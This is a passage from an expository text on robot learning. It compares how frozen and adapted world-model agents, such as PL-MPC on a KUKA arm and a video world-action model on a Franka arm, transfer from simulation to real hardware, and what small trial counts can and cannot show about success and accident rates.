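Frozen agents sometimes work on real robots, as the drones in earlier sections did. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) gives an example of one that plans at decision time. A KUKA arm holds a wrench and has to place it over a nut on an upright bolt. If the wrench touches the nut, the nut may turn, and the arm has to realign the wrench. The agent, PL-MPC, is in the same family as TD-MPC2 and was trained entirely in simulation, with nuts 46 millimetres wide.

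PL-MPC differs from its predecessor, TD-M(PC)², in how it learns values, in how its policy imitates the planner, and in penalizing plans when its value networks disagree about the final state. The real-robot results were:

| Nut width | Trials | Success (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 mm, as in training | 31 | 74.2 | 56.8–86.3 |
| 36 mm, new | 15 | 80.0 | 54.8–93.0 |
| 30 mm, new | 15 | 33.3 | 15.2–58.3 |
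| Both new sizes | 30 | 56.7 | 39.2–72.6 |

The arm did as well with the 36-millimetre nut as with the one it had trained on, but much worse with the smallest, so the combined figure for the two new sizes represents neither well. TD-M(PC)² succeeded less often on every size (61.3%, 73.3% and 20.0%), but each of these differences could be due to chance.

In 200 simulated trials with the training size, PL-MPC succeeded 81.0% of the time, 7 points more than on the real arm. The confidence interval for this gap runs from no loss to a loss of about 24 points, so the results don't show that the gap is small. The success criteria also differ. The simulator checks the wrench's position at the end of the episode, while a real trial succeeds if the wrench goes onto the nut before time runs out.

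The set-up avoids some of the difficulties that made the other robots fail. A separate pretrained program locates the wrench and the nut using a depth camera, so the world model never processes an image. The agent commands small displacements, and a conventional controller moves the joints to produce them. By contrast, the Go2's planner chooses target positions for 12 joints, so its results depend directly on how the feet grip the floor. Boyalakuntla and colleagues didn't add weight or change the friction, so their trials test the ordinary gap between a simulator and a laboratory.

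Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, report an early result with a setup less shielded from real-world conditions. Their model takes ordinary colour images and generates predicted future video together with the robot's actions. It started from a large pretrained video model and then learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, with varied textures, lighting, cameras and object positions.

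On a real Franka arm, with no real demonstrations, the method lifted a banana and a brick in 5 of 10 trials each. It opened a drawer and put a strawberry into a bowl in 2 of 10 trials each. Its average success rate over the 40 trials was 35%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. A standard imitation policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task averaged 25%. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the two methods differ in both architecture and data.

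They also show predicted video frames beside real ones from the strawberry task, and the two match closely while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. That task had one of the two lowest success rates, so plausible video is again a poor guide to success. They don't report the model's success rate in simulation, so its transfer gap is unknown.

### What 15 or 30 trials can show

A small number of trials is enough to establish the largest differences. The frozen Go2 succeeded in 0 of 15 trials on the slope, so its true success rate there is probably below about 20%. The fine-tuned robot succeeded in 14 of 15, so its true rate is probably between 70% and 99%. These ranges are far apart, so the fine-tuning clearly helped on those panels. But 15 trials are too few to distinguish a robot that fails one time in four from one that fails one time in a hundred, a difference that would matter a great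 deal to an operator.

Measuring how often accidents happen takes far more trials. If a robot completes 30 runs without an accident, its accident rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without an accident. Suliga's arm takes 28 seconds per step, so at about eight steps per run, 300 runs would take almost 19 hours, not counting time to reset the box.

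Repeated trials also share the same robot, the same surface and often the same trained weights. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested one trained policy per method on the arm. In one of their simulated tasks, separate training runs of PL-MPC had a mean score of 387 with a standard deviation of 255, so a policy from another training run might have performed noticeably better or worse on the arm.

The choice of shift affects the results even more. Researchers who want to demonstrate adaptation need a change that breaks the frozen model, such as Teflon, hidden weights or reversed commands. A frozen success rate of zero therefore shows how severe the chosen test was, rather than how often frozen models fail in deployment. When the teams did not alter the physics, the frozen DRAW agent completed laps, the KUKA arm succeeded in about three-quarters of its trials with the familiar nut, and Suliga's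 arm succeeded in 87% of its runs. Frozen agents can still fail in this milder test, as DreamerV3 did on the ordinary track.

The frozen agents in these comparisons may also not be the best available. Neither Suliga's nor Lanier's team included a frozen agent that had trained on varied physics and could infer the change from recent experience. Until someone runs that comparison on hardware, we won't know whether an agent could get part of the apparent benefit of retraining by adapting without new weights.

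The published results mostly leave out safety. For the Go2, Levy and colleagues report the distance covered, which doesn't distinguish a robot that stops after 0.7 metres from one that falls there. For the two arms, a failed trial may be a harmless miss or a hard collision, and neither team reports contact forces. Leaving the track ends a Duckiebot's run, but Lanier and colleagues don't count these exits separately for every method.

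Collecting data for adaptation carries its own risk. Lanier's team used a human driver and limited the random commands to safe ones. The Go2 collected its data under the control of its own planner, starting with a model that had failed every test on the slope. Levy and colleagues don't say how often the robot fell during those 35.7 minutes.
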